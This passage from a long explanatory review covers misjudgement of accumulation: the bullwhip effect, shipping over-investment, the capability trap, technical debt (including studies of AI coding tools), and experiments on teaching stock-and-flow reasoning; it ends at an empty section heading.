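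Test scores did not predict results in the game. Among the 25 students with usable records, the rank correlation was −0.21 (p = 0.32), so students with better test scores managed slightly worse, if anything. The rough 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.56 to 0.20 is evidence against a strong positive link but is consistent with a weak one. The students came from two classes that had drawn different cards, and the correlation was −0.50 in the class of 10 and 0.06 in the class of 15. Strohhecker noticed a cluster of seven students who did rather badly on the test and extremely well in the game, and suggested that intelligence, interests or other knowledge might matter too.

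The game may not have required much understanding of accumulation. Students used a worksheet to calculate the inventory each week and wrote each order in the row for the week when it would arrive, so they had a running total and a record of the supply line. They only had to decide how much inventory to keep in reserve against random demand, which the paper problems do not test.

Practice can also improve control without improving understanding. Sterman describes an experiment in which Broadbent and Aston asked people to manage a model of the British economy. They controlled it better with enough experience, but their explanations of how the economy worked hardly changed.

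## Evidence from firms and markets

Managers of real firms have years of practice and lose money when they order too much, so they may avoid mistakes that people make in a laboratory game. Researchers have looked for those mistakes in company accounts, the market for ships and a single firm. Each kind of evidence has gaps that experiments don't.

### The bullwhip effect in company data

Case studies have found the bullwhip effect in supply chains for pasta, soup, frozen dinners, toys and groceries. Bray and Mendelson (2012) warn in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* that such cases are a poor guide to how common the effect is, because studies tend to feature companies that have it.

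*In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) examined whole industries in the United States. It counted an industry as having the effect if the flow of goods into it varied more than its sales. Wholesale industries had the effect, but retail industries generally did not, nor did most manufacturing industries.

Seasonal demand explains much of this result. A toy maker that sells most of its goods before Christmas can spread production over the year, so its production varies less than its sales. A bullwhip effect appeared in 39 of the 75 industries before regular seasonal variation was removed from the data, and in 61 afterwards. The second figure is more relevant to human error, because firms can predict seasonal changes in demand. But suppliers still have to cope with the seasonal variation in their orders.

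Bray and Mendelson used quarterly accounts from more than 4,000 public US companies between 1974 and 2008. Because company accounts don't list orders, Bray and Mendelson estimated what each firm made or bought by adding the change in its inventory to its sales, both valued at cost. Inventory is a stock, and this calculation gives its inflow by adding the change in the stock to the outflow. If a firm sells goods that cost $100 million while its inventory grows from $50 million to $70 million, it must have made or bought goods that cost $120 million.

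By this measure, 65 per cent of firms had a bullwhip effect. On average, the variance of their estimated orders was 15.8 per cent higher than the variance of their sales, and for the median firm it was 6.7 per cent higher. The table shows the average difference for each sector, as a percentage of the variance of sales, and two components of that difference.

| Sector | Overall | Seasonal part | Part due to changes in demand known less than three months ahead |
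|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | −3.2 | −12.5 | +4.6 |
| Wholesale | +17.8 | −3.6 | +8.0 |
| Manufacturing | +19.6 | −3.9 | +11.4 |
| Mining, oil and gas | +10.0 | −1.8 | +6.6 |

Retailers also amplified unexpected changes in demand, but they smoothed seasonal changes enough to offset this. Their overall amplification does not differ significantly from zero.

The two studies' results for manufacturing differ mainly because one used industry totals and the other used data from individual firms. If one firm over-orders while a rival cuts back, the industry total hardly changes, so the firms' separate swings are hidden. Seasonal smoothing still shows up in the totals because an event like Christmas affects every toy maker at once. When Bray and Mendelson combined the firms in their sample into broader and broader industries, the average effect fell from 15.8 per cent to 5.5, then 1.2, then −1.7.

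Two other datasets support the finding for firms. *An Empirical Study of the Bullwhip Effect in China* (2014) covers more than 1,200 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen between 2002 and 2009, and more than two-thirds of them showed the effect. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect Using Two-Echelon Data* matches American suppliers with their major customers, so its data more closely resemble the beer game's chain of players. On average, variability was 90 per cent higher at the supplier than at the customer, and the effect also appeared in retail.

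Firms differ widely, however. In Bray and Mendelson's sample, 35 per cent had no bullwhip effect, and only 24 per cent had one between half and twice the average. The average also fell by a third after 1995. Better information technology may have helped, but many other things changed too.

### Good reasons for uneven orders

In 1997 Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang set out four causes of the bullwhip effect that arise even when managers act sensibly, so the effect alone does not prove that anyone made a mistake.

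Combining orders is the simplest cause of the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more than sales. A shop that sells 10 units a week and pays a fixed fee for each delivery may order 40 units every fourth week. Its sales never vary, but its supplier receives orders of 40, 0, 0 and 0. Lai found in 2005 that such batching was a major cause of the effect in data on 3,754 products from a Spanish supermarket chain. A price promotion can produce the same pattern, because a shop that expects a discount every fourth week has good reason to wait for it.

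Rationing gives competing customers a reason to place phantom orders. Customers cut their orders sharply once supplies recover, but by then the supplier may have expanded to meet demand that never existed. Bray and Mendelson cite two studies of the semiconductor industry, published in 2005 and 2007, that found inefficiencies from this kind of gaming between customers and producers.

The fourth cause, forecasting, most resembles the behaviour in the beer game. Suppose a retailer sells 100 units a week and keeps five weeks' sales, or 500 units, in stock and on order. Sales rise to 110, and the retailer expects them to stay there. Its target is now 550 units, so it orders 110 to replace what it sold and 50 more to reach the new target. A 10 per cent rise in sales has produced a 60 per cent rise in orders. If sales return to 100 the next week, the retailer orders only 50. It has counted everything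 on order, so its β is 1, and its only mistake was to expect the rise to last.

Bray and Mendelson reach a similar conclusion with a model of a firm that minimises the costs of having too much or too little inventory or production capacity. If errors in inventory cost relatively more, the firm may do best to let production swing so that its inventory stays steady, but if errors in capacity cost more, it should smooth production. Two firms with the same sales can therefore order very differently while both minimise their costs.

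To tell error from good sense, a researcher would need to know what each manager expected customers to buy and how much was already on order, and the accounts contain neither. They record only goods that firms acquired, so they omit exaggerated orders that suppliers never filled. Quarterly figures also hide most swings that last only a few weeks, including the shop's monthly orders of 40.

Demand changes that firms learned of less than three months ahead accounted for 51 per cent of the amplification of non-seasonal demand, which is consistent with managers overreacting to surprises. But 30 per cent came from changes that firms could foresee more than nine months ahead. The beer game does not represent firms with that much notice well, because its players react to whatever order arrives that week.

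### Ordering ships in a boom

Profits are a better test than the variability of orders, because a firm with a good reason to order heavily should not regularly lose money by doing so. Greenwood and Hanson applied this test to dry bulk shipping, which carries loose cargo such as grain, coal and iron ore, in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (2015). A new ship takes roughly two to four years to arrive, so owners who order during a boom don't know what the market will be like when they take delivery.

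Greenwood and Hanson compared ships' earnings, used-ship prices and the industry's orders for new ships with owners' later returns. The return on a ship includes its earnings and any change in its resale value. For example, an owner might buy a used ship for $60 million in a boom, earn $10 million with it in a year, and sell it for $40 million. The owner would lose $10 million, a return of about −17 per cent. If a safe investment would have paid 3 per cent, the excess return would be about −20 per cent.

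When current earnings from shipping were high, used ships were expensive and the industry invested heavily in new ones, but later returns were low. High ship prices and heavy investment also predicted low excess returns between 1976 and 2010.

Greenwood and Hanson attribute this to two errors. Owners expect a rise in demand to last longer than it does, and they only partly allow for the ships their competitors will order in response to the same boom. An invented example shows how the errors combine. Suppose a boom lifts a ship's earnings from $4 million to $10 million a year, and half the increase will fade before any new ship arrives. Twenty owners each consider ordering one ship, and each new ship reduces every ship's annual earnings by $0.3 million.

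| What an owner allows for | Expected earnings of a new ship ($ million a year) |
|---|---|
| Only the owner's own ship | 9.7 |
| The owner's own ship and the fading of demand | 6.7 |
| All 20 new ships, but not the fading of demand | 4 |
| All 20 new ships and the fading of demand | 1 |

Suppose a ship must earn $5 million a year to pay for itself, and 20 owners each forecast demand perfectly but ignore their competitors. Each owner orders a ship, and each ship then earns $1 million a year. The market had room for six new ships, which would have earned $5.2 million each.

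This resembles neglect of the supply line, although the owners may remember everything they ordered themselves. They overlook the investment other firms have already begun, as Sterman expected of commercial builders. Their error is also similar to the one in his investment game, where players missed the effect of their own orders on demand. Here the effect comes from many firms responding to the same high earnings, rather than from one player who controls the whole sector.

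Owners who cannot see one another's plans might order too many ships in a particular boom without being biased. But they would then order too few about as often, and high investment would not predict low returns. A more serious alternative to bias is that owners may accept lower returns during a boom because they feel richer or see less danger of loss. That could explain returns that are lower than usual, but it does not easily explain returns that owners could have expected to be lower than those on a safe investment.

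The owners also knew less than researchers who look back over the whole period. Someone ordering a ship in 1980 had seen fewer booms end and had to estimate from those how quickly earnings would fall. An owner could learn sensibly from them and still expect the boom to last longer than it would. Ships take years to build, so thirty-five years contain few complete cycles, and even the researchers had limited evidence about how booms usually end.

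Greenwood and Hanson estimated a model with both errors and found that it could account for the pattern of prices, investment and returns. They inferred owners' beliefs from their actions, so different beliefs might fit too. *An analysis of irrational behaviour in container shipping*, a master's thesis, tested the same two ideas on container ships. The thesis supports the first error, because investors valued ships as if high earnings would last much longer than they did. High investment was again followed by low returns, but the relation was not statistically significant, so the thesis rejects the second error, neglect of competitors. A non-significant result is weak grounds for rejecting it, but the evidence is still stronger for the first error than for the second.

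### The capability trap

The shipping data do not show how owners explained their results. Repenning and Sterman (2002) studied managers' explanations in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* by following one firm's attempt to improve two of its core business processes. They concluded that success depended on how managers explained poor performance and on the delay between investing in improvement and seeing the reward.

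A firm's capability, meaning how much its people and equipment can produce in an hour of work, is a stock. Maintenance, training and fixing the causes of faults add to it, while wear and staff turnover drain it. Cutting that work immediately frees time for production, but capability declines only gradually. In an invented example, a team works 40 hours a week and needs 10 hours of maintenance to keep its capability constant. For every six hours of weekly maintenance it skips, it produces 0.3 fewer units per hour the next month.

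| Month | Hours producing | Hours on maintenance | Units per hour | Units per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 | 10.0 | 300 |
| 1 | 36 | 4 | 10.0 | 360 |
| 2 | 36 | 4 | 9.7 | 349 |
| 3 | 36 | 4 | 9.4 | 338 |
| 4 | 36 | 4 | 9.1 | 328 |
| 5 | 36 | 4 | 8.8 | 317 |
| 6 | 36 | 4 | 8.5 | 306 |
| 7 | 36 | 4 | 8.2 | 295 |
| 8 | 40 | 0 | 7.9 | 316 |
| 9 | 40 | 0 | 7.4 | 296 |

After month 0, the manager tells the team to work harder to raise output. The team can't add hours, so it cuts maintenance, and output rises by a fifth. Output stays above its original level for six months, then falls below it in month 7. The manager applies more pressure, and the team gives up its last four hours of maintenance. Output recovers for a month and then falls again, and the team has no maintenance hours left to shift to production.

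Restoring capability lowers output at first. If the team had instead spent 16 hours a week on maintenance from month 8, its output that month would have dropped to 190 units, and it would have needed seven months to restore its capability. A manager under pressure to raise output this quarter has little reason to allow that drop.

The manager can also draw the wrong lesson. Suspecting the team of idling, the manager tells it to work harder and sees output rise by a fifth. Output would have risen just as much if the team had been wasting six hours a week, so the suspicion seems correct. When output later declines, the manager may conclude that the team is slacking again. The pressure came just before the improvement but months before the decline, so a manager who judges by closeness in time will credit it with the improvement and not connect it with the decline.

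If the team had been idle, the extra output would have lasted as long as the pressure did, whereas a gain from skipping maintenance fades. To tell which explanation is right, the manager has to watch for several months and know how the team spends its time. If the team hides its shortcuts, perhaps for fear of blame, the manager won't see the evidence that would correct their view.

Successful maintenance is easy to overlook because its result is a breakdown that doesn't happen. Repenning and Sterman made this point in the title of their article "Nobody ever gets credit for fixing problems that never happened". *The capability trap* (2024), a summary of that article, describes the remedy as recognising the structure that produces the trap rather than blaming people.

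The case study can establish that managers' explanations for poor performance affected whether improvement succeeded in one firm. Comparing two processes within that firm removes differences in ownership and company policy, though the processes themselves differ. The study can't show how common the trap is. Repenning and Sterman also developed their theory from the events they use to illustrate it, so those events don't test it independently. A stronger test would follow many teams through similar cuts, record the hours they spent on maintenance, and ask managers for their explanations before output began to fall.

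## Technical debt in software

Technical debt is the extra future work that comes from choosing a quicker but worse solution now. A programmer in a hurry may copy a block of code into a second place, or skip the tests that would catch a later mistake. The program works and the team meets its deadline. Months later, another programmer corrects a fault in one copy of the code without knowing that the other exists. In *Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt* (2019), Becker, Fagerholm and colleagues trace the idea to an article by the programmer Ward Cunningham and note that teams often take on such debt without meaning to.

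Technical debt is a stock. Shortcuts add to it, and refactoring, rewriting code so that it does the same thing but is easier to change, reduces it. The principal is the work of undoing a shortcut, and the interest is the extra time every later task takes until someone does that work. A team can't count its debt directly and mostly notices that work has become slower.

### A shortcut on every task

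Suppose a team takes one shortcut on every task. Each shortcut saves 1 hour now and adds 0.05 hours, or three minutes, to every later task. By task n the team has taken n − 1 earlier shortcuts, so compared with a team that takes none, it saves

1 − 0.05 × (n − 1) hours on task n

and n − 0.025 × n × (n − 1) hours in total.

| Task | Time lost to earlier shortcuts (hours) | Saving on this task (hours) | Total saving so far (hours) |
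|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.25 |
| 21 | 1 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 31 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 7.75 |
| 41 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 51 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −12.75 |

The saving on each task falls to zero at task 21. The team is still 10.5 hours ahead, so a manager who reviewed the policy then would call it a success. The total saving reaches zero at task 41, and the team falls further behind with each task after that.

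Yet the next shortcut always looks like a gain of one hour. Compared with a team that had never taken shortcuts, the team needs one more hour for task 41 if it takes another shortcut, and two more if it does the task properly. Giving up shortcuts therefore slows the present task, just as restoring maintenance does in the capability trap. The decline is also hard to notice, because each task takes only three minutes longer than the one before, and no single shortcut accounts for the lost hours.

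When later delays are counted, a shortcut is worth taking only if fewer than 20 tasks remain, because 20 delays of three minutes use up the hour it saved. On a project of 41 tasks, a shortcut on the first task saves one hour but delays later work by two hours. Taking shortcuts on all 41 tasks saves no time overall, but taking them only on the last 20 saves 10.5 hours.

The same reasoning applies to removing a shortcut. If removal takes two hours, it saves time overall only when more than 40 tasks remain. A team that puts off refactoring may therefore reach a point where keeping the shortcut takes less time than removing it, even though removing it earlier would have saved time.

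### Not foreseeing the cost and discounting it

Two developers can take the same shortcut for different reasons. One misjudges the later work, thinking about the hour saved without realising how the extra minutes on each task will add up. The other knows that the shortcut will add two hours of work over the next 40 tasks, but discounts future work, caring less than half as much about those hours as about the hour saved today.

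The two developers' code looks the same, but they need different remedies. Seeing the table might change the mind of the developer who misperceived the cost. The one who discounts the cost already knows what is in it, and would need a reason to care about the later hours, such as a bonus that depends on next year's work.

### What developers want in return for waiting

Becker and colleagues asked 33 developers at two large Greek software companies to imagine managing a project that was ahead of schedule. The developers could spend a spare week, five days, either building a feature that was due in the next round of work or adding a new library, a package of ready-made code. The library would add no new features but had a 60 per cent chance of saving time during the project. The developers stated the smallest saving, in days, that would make them choose the library. They answered first for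 a one-year project, then for projects of up to ten years.

Most wanted a larger saving from a longer project. The study turned these answers into a yearly discount rate:

rate = ln(F/P)/t

The annual rate is ln(F/P)/t, where P is the saving a developer wanted from a one-year project, F is the saving they wanted from a longer one, and t is the number of extra years. Someone who wanted to save 10 days on a one-year project and 20 on a two-year project has a rate of ln 2, or 69 per cent. The median rate was about 70 per cent for the second year and fell to about 40 per cent by the fifth, still far above the interest on an ordinary loan.

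The developers' answers ranged from 1 day to 80, and three people at one of the companies wanted the same saving however long the project lasted. Adding the library takes five days and has a 60 per cent chance of saving time, so any answer below 8.3 days implies an expected loss. Some developers said they had calculated this and added a margin for the risk.

Fagerholm, Becker and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Discounting in Software Engineering*, put the same question to 129 professionals and students in six countries. Answers ranged from 1 to 700 days, and the median discount rate was again high for short projects and lower for longer ones. The researchers also gave each person a score. A 9 means the person wanted the same saving regardless of the project's length, and lower scores mean more discounting.

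Breadth of experience was the only background factor that made a significant difference (p = 0.02). Participants ticked which of seven kinds of work they had been responsible for, such as testing, maintenance or project management. The median score was 2.46 for those with the narrowest experience, 4.26 for those in the middle and 9 for those with the broadest. Age, years of work and amount of training showed no connection with the score. Fagerholm and colleagues speculate that people who have held several roles find it easier to imagine the later consequences. The result needs repeating, since one of the several factors tested could have reached significance by chance.

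The scores may also reflect how people read the question. Suppose a developer thinks a worthwhile library should save 10 days for every year of the project, and so asks for 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 days for projects of one to five years, and 100 days for a ten-year project. The formula gives this developer a discount rate of 69 per cent for the second year, 40 per cent for the fifth, and a score of 2.43. These figures almost exactly match the Greek medians and the median for people with narrow experience. Yet the developer may just expect more from a library that the team will use for longer, and not be impatient. One of the Greek developers explained that the library had to pay back the time "at least over every year".

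Fagerholm, De los Ríos and colleagues (2022) combined a similar choice with interviews. Participants again tended to discount later outcomes, but individuals differed greatly.

Even if the answers measure discounting, they can't show whether developers misperceive technical debt. Respondents are told the chance of a saving and say how large it must be. They don't have to predict how today's code will slow later work, or to add up many small delays. To test for misperception, researchers could give developers the figures for the shortcut example and ask how long task 41 will take. Developers who answered correctly and still took the shortcut on the first task would be discounting the later delays, or would have some other reason for accepting them.

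### When technical debt is worth taking on

Teams often have good reasons to accept the debt. A team may be building a prototype to show customers and then throw away, so there will be few later tasks to slow down. The project may also be cancelled. If there is an even chance that work will stop after the first of 41 tasks, a shortcut on that task adds one hour of later work on average instead of two, which is no more than the hour it saves. A shortcut can also be worth more than that hour if it lets a company find out sooner whether anyone wants the product.

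Fagerholm and colleagues add that staff turnover, incentives and how a firm divides its work can make discounting reasonable. In the shortcut example, a developer who will join another team after ten more tasks saves an hour and loses only half an hour to the consequences, while colleagues lose the rest. This developer may foresee all the lost time and care about next year as much as today, but the firm still ends up with too much debt. A repository full of shortcuts is therefore poor evidence that its developers failed to foresee the consequences.

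### Repositories that adopted AI coding tools

AI coding tools let people produce code faster, so people could also be adding technical debt faster. Researchers have looked for this in open-source repositories, where the code and its full history are public.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant that can change many files at once. The researchers identified 806 repositories that had adopted Cursor by finding its configuration files, which also showed when each project started using it. Most started between August 2024 and March 2025. The comparison group was 1,380 repositories with a similar history of activity that had not adopted Cursor.

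Projects that adopt a new tool may have been growing quickly anyway, so the study compared changes over time in repositories with and without Cursor. If warnings rose by 40 per cent in the repositories with Cursor and by 10 per cent in similar ones without it, the difference would be the estimated effect of Cursor. The estimate is correct only if the two groups would have developed in the same way without Cursor.

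The study measured technical debt by static analysis, in which a program inspects code without running it. The program counted warnings about possible faults and scored the code's cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard it would be for a person to follow.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used almost the same method to study autonomous coding agents, which can write a whole set of changes and submit it for approval. The study separated 401 repositories with no sign of earlier AI editor use from 117 that had already used one. The table shows the average change after repositories adopted agents.

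| | Cursor | Agents, no earlier AI editor | Agents after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added per month | +29% | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) per month | +3% (not significant) | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain was no longer detectable after two months. The increases in warnings and complexity lasted throughout the six months for which the study reports monthly effects. Repositories that adopted agents without first using an AI editor kept adding more code for at least six months, while those that already had an AI editor gained little speed from agents and their code still became more complex.

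Most of the extra warnings and complexity in the Cursor study came from having more code. In a second analysis that adjusted for the growth of each codebase, He and colleagues found that Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by only 9 per cent. More code can still mean more upkeep, but these results are weaker evidence that the code itself was worse.

The same analysis found that repositories slowed down after warnings or complexity increased. Its coefficients imply that doubling complexity reduces the lines added in the following month by about 39 per cent, and that doubling warnings reduces them by about a third. The paper gives larger figures, 64.5 and 50.3 per cent, but these are the increases in lines added that its coefficients would predict if complexity or warnings were halved.

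This slowdown is too small to explain why the extra speed vanished. Complexity would have had to more than quadruple to cancel the gain from Cursor, but it rose by only 42 per cent. He and colleagues think many developers tried the tool enthusiastically, became frustrated and stopped using it. The configuration file shows that someone in the project started using Cursor, but not how much they used it or for how long. The early speed and later slump resemble the shortcut example, but technical debt probably accounts for only part of the slump.

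A more serious problem with the agent study is that, in the repositories that already had an AI editor, complexity was significantly higher than expected two months before the first agent contributed any code. Agents can't have caused that difference. Agarwal and colleagues found other isolated differences before adoption and call them concerning. The group that already had an AI editor also had only 73 comparison repositories. The two studies share three authors and most of their method, so a flaw in the shared method would affect both.

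Six months is also a short time to judge a debt. If the team in the shortcut example finished four tasks a month, it would be about 10 hours ahead after six months and would not fall behind until the eleventh month.

### What static analysis leaves out

Static analysis bases its warnings and complexity scores on the contents of the code alone, so they are little help in predicting how much time the code will add to later tasks. That also depends on how often the team works on it. A slightly awkward file that the team edits every day may add hours, whereas a tangled one that nobody opens again adds no time. Static analysis also produces false alarms, so He and colleagues treat the number of warnings as an estimate of how much there is to check.

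Some mistakes that create a lot of later work don't show up in any one file. Suppose one part of a program stores prices with tax and another stores them without. Each part may be short, tidy and free of warnings, but every programmer who connects them will have to discover the difference. Static analysis also can't show whether anyone on the team understands the code. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) mentions poor understanding of the code as a risk for future research to examine, since developers who leave more of the thinking to an AI assistant may know less about their own program.

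The complexity score could also overstate the problem. Its designers had human programmers in mind, and code that a person finds hard to follow may be no trouble for an AI agent, though this helps only if agents do the later work. A better measure of debt would be the time and effort that later changes take.

### Later work on AI-written code

Borg and colleagues ran an experiment with 151 people, nearly all of them professional developers, to test whether AI-assisted code contains more technical debt. Some participants added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. New participants then each received one of the resulting programs at random and had to extend it without AI. If AI-assisted code did contain more debt, the people who inherited it should have taken longer to extend it.

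In the first group of developers, those with an AI assistant had a median completion time 30.7 per cent shorter than those without one. The developers who later worked on the AI-assisted code did not take significantly longer than those who worked on the other code, and the quality of the code they produced was not significantly different. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that AI-written code is always harder to maintain, because developers were randomly assigned to programs and the main measure was how long they took.

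But the experiment covers only one round of changes. In the shortcut example, a single shortcut adds three minutes to the next task, and people's working times vary far too much for an experiment of this size to detect such a small difference. The experiment can rule out a large immediate harm more easily than a small one that accumulates. It also took place in late 2024, before autonomous coding agents were common, and its assistants worked under closer human control than those agents do. The quality score came from CodeScene, the company that employs the study's first author, though the result for completion time doesn't depend on that score.

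*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) followed 508 files written by AI agents and 508 written by people in the same 100 open-source repositories for at least six months. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many later commits as the human-written ones, and each change affected a smaller part of the file. The gap narrowed from the fourth month. Over the whole period, the agents' files received 1,543 commits, 9 per cent fewer than the 1,695 for the human-written files.

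Bug fixes made up a smaller share of the changes to the agents' files, 12 per cent against 17 per cent, and new features made up a larger share. This could mean the agents' code worked well. Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may also have avoided code they found hard to understand, or that some of the files may not have been in active use. A file that people are afraid to change would seem easy to maintain by this measure, although it may have the most technical debt in the project. People made 83 per cent of the commits to the agents' files, so it still mattered in these projects how easily a human could follow the code.

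AI coding tools can also create work for people other than their users. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examines Microsoft's open-source projects after the 2021 preview of GitHub Copilot, an early AI assistant that suggested code as people typed. It compares projects in programming languages that Copilot officially supported with projects in other languages. Less experienced contributors produced more code, and submissions needed 2.4 per cent more rework before the projects accepted them. The most experienced developers reviewed 6.5 per cent more code and made 19 per cent fewer commits of their own.

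Xu and colleagues treat the rework as a sign of growing technical debt, but it could equally mean that reviewers prevented some debt by making contributors improve the code before it entered the project. The study shows more clearly who did the extra work. A newcomer who submits code quickly saves time but takes up more of a reviewer's, so the newcomer has little reason to slow down even if both foresee the extra work.

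The open-source results may not apply to companies, which can require staff to keep using a tool and to review one another's work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the program. The company came close to the goal in the tenth month, when it labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI.

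The rates at which developers reverted changes, or fixed them soon after they went in, stayed flat, which suggests the new code was not much worse. With Cursor, work had slowed down after two months, but here output kept rising as developers gained experience with the tools. Better AI models came out during the same period, however, and could have hidden some slowing caused by debt. Developers benefited most in newer repositories and hardly at all in the oldest ones. The old code may already have carried a lot of debt, but it also differed from new code in other ways, including the programming languages.

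A flat revert rate is reassuring about obvious failures but much less so about technical debt, because people usually revert a change when it breaks something, and code with a lot of debt can work well. A flat rate also means that the number of reverted changes grows in proportion to output, so if output per engineer doubles, a team of the same size has twice as many failures to deal with.

People may also have become less likely to notice problems. Each reviewer at the company handled about twice as many pull requests as before, automated checks covered more of them than human reviewers did, and more of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) similarly found less human review where there was more evidence of AI automation across 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80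 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was lower for AI-assisted ones, with a median gap of about 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it.

None of these studies compares what happens to the same program over several years with and without AI. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) have published a plan for a closer comparison in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, but no results yet. They will take problems that programmers fixed before 2021, give AI agents the code as it was just before each fix, and ask them to solve the same problem. They will then compare the agents' versions with the human ones and examine whether debt builds up faster from one release to the next. The agents may have seen some of the original fixes in their training data, which could make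 their code look more like a person's. The study will measure debt by static analysis, so it won't show how much the debt slows the next programmer.

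## Training, displays and aids that reduce the errors

Most experiments on remedies address the simplest of these errors, misjudging a total from its inflows and outflows. Researchers have tried semester-long courses, short prompts and computers that calculate the total for people. Nearly all the experiments tested people straight afterwards, whereas voters and managers meet their next problem months later, without anyone to hint that it involves accumulation.

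### Courses in system dynamics

Sterman (2009), in *Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?*, tested students partway through MIT's introductory system dynamics course, after two classes devoted to stocks and flows, plus some reading and one assignment on them. About a week after the assignment was due, 167 students each used one of eight pairs of flows to draw how the number of people in a store changed. Sterman compared their drawings with those of the previous year's class, who had done the same task on their first day.

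| Flows | Wrong, first day of the 2007 course (%) | Wrong, ninth class of the 2008 course (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 21 | 15 |
| Inflow changing in a straight line | 46 | 15 |
| Inflow following a curve | 64 | 41 |
| All | 46 | 25 |

The share of all students who copied the shape of the inflow or net flow fell from 33 to 13 per cent. The two classes had similar backgrounds, but students were not assigned to them at random. Students who had solved the store problem on the first day did no better on the later drawing than those who had failed it. Sterman takes this as a sign that the course helped, though it could also mean the two tests have little in common. Most students had already played the beer game, which made no detectable difference to their scores.

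*Does correlation heuristic dependence reduce due to classroom teaching?* (Choudhary, Rao and Dutt, 2023) reports a study with a stronger design. It followed 90 students who had applied for a modelling course at the Indian Institute of Technology Mandi. A computer chose 45 of them at random for the course, which took 42 hours over five months. All 90 answered the store questions at the start, then made four of the store drawings in the middle of the semester and four at the end.

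| Test | On the course (% correct) | Turned away (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Start: fullest minute | 18 | 20 |
| Start: emptiest minute | 18 | 16 |
| Middle: average of four drawings | 48 | 31 |
| End: average of four drawings | 79 | 23 |

The last four drawings were mostly harder than the first four, yet the students on the course did much better on them. The students who had been turned away may have put less effort into the final test, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 56 points. The course students still used the correlation heuristic. Across all eight drawings, 59 per cent of their wrong answers copied the shape of a flow, compared with 86 per cent in the other group.

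Other attempts have had mixed results. In *Can Students Learn Stock-Flow-Thinking?*, Kainz and Ossimitz (2002) gave students a 90-minute crash course, and average scores on the easiest bathtub problem rose from 36 to 54 per cent. But only 64 of the 94 students took the second test, which was almost the same as the first. Sterman notes that the weaker students may have stayed away.

Sterman also reviews three experiments that Pala and Vennix published in 2005. Students on a system dynamics course improved more on the store problem than students on a research methods course. In the other two experiments, which had no comparison group, students did worse on a manufacturing problem after a full semester and no better on a climate problem. Students may therefore learn to solve one kind of stock-flow problem without recognising other kinds. The MIT and IIT studies can't show whether this is true,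 because both tested students on store problems and neither followed them after the course.

### A short lesson with later tests

In *Conquering Stock Flow Failure*, Lungwitz tested whether an online lesson of about 20 minutes had a lasting effect. One group studied a worked example that explained the main principles and received hints on two practice problems. A second group had the same lesson plus a task to encourage analytical thinking, some motivation and a prompt to use a general problem-solving strategy. A control group had neither lesson.

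According to its abstract, *Conquering Stock Flow Failure* had 241 participants and was the first study to test long-term effects. Immediately after the lesson, the group with the fuller version did best on six problems and the control group did worst. Everyone, including the control group, then received feedback with explanations. Lungwitz tested 129 of them again after one to two months and 73 after two and a half years. All three groups had improved on their first scores.

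After Lungwitz adjusted for factors such as sex, mathematics grades and motivation, the fuller lesson still predicted better answers to questions about stocks after one to two months (p = 0.029), but not better drawings. After two and a half years, neither lesson made a significant difference on either kind of problem, though a moderate benefit could easily go undetected among 73 people in three groups.

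The control group also received explanations after the first test, so the later tests compare people who had one round of teaching with people who had two. The feedback may have helped everyone, as the abstract suggests, but without a group that received none, Lungwitz can't separate its effect from that of practice. The people who came back had done better than average on the first test, so the results may not hold for those who struggle most.

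### Comparing two problems

People might recognise accumulation in a new setting if they first work out what two other problems have in common. Gonzalez and Wong (2011), in *Understanding stocks and flows through analogy*, gave 63 people two practice problems with the same graph, one about a bank account and the other about a water tank. The instructions pointed out when inflow was above outflow and when it was below. Participants sketched the stock, wrote down what the problems had in common, and then did the store problem.

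| Practice graph compared with the store graph | People | Fullest (% correct) | Emptiest (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same shape of stock, similar appearance | 20 | 75 | 80 |
| Same shape of stock, different appearance | 12 | 50 | 58 |
| Different shape of stock, similar appearance | 18 | 39 | 33 |
| Different shape of stock, different appearance | 13 | 46 | 46 |

The first group did well, but its practice graph was essentially the store graph with a different story. These participants could have reused their answer without understanding why it was right. The second group had to apply the idea to a graph that looked different and did not do significantly better than the last group.

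In a second experiment, with 83 people, the two practice graphs also differed from each other in most groups. Practising on problems whose stock had the same shape as the store's made no significant difference overall, but it did seem to help the 25 people who had drawn a stock wrongly during practice. Of these, 8 of the 12 who had practised on the same shape then found the minute when the store was fullest, compared with 3 of the other 13. The subgroup was small, so this result needs repeating.

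Neither experiment shows that comparing problems works better than explaining the rule, because every group did both. Even after step-by-step instructions on drawing the stock, 38 per cent of people in the first experiment failed to draw it correctly in either practice problem.

### Prompts just before a decision

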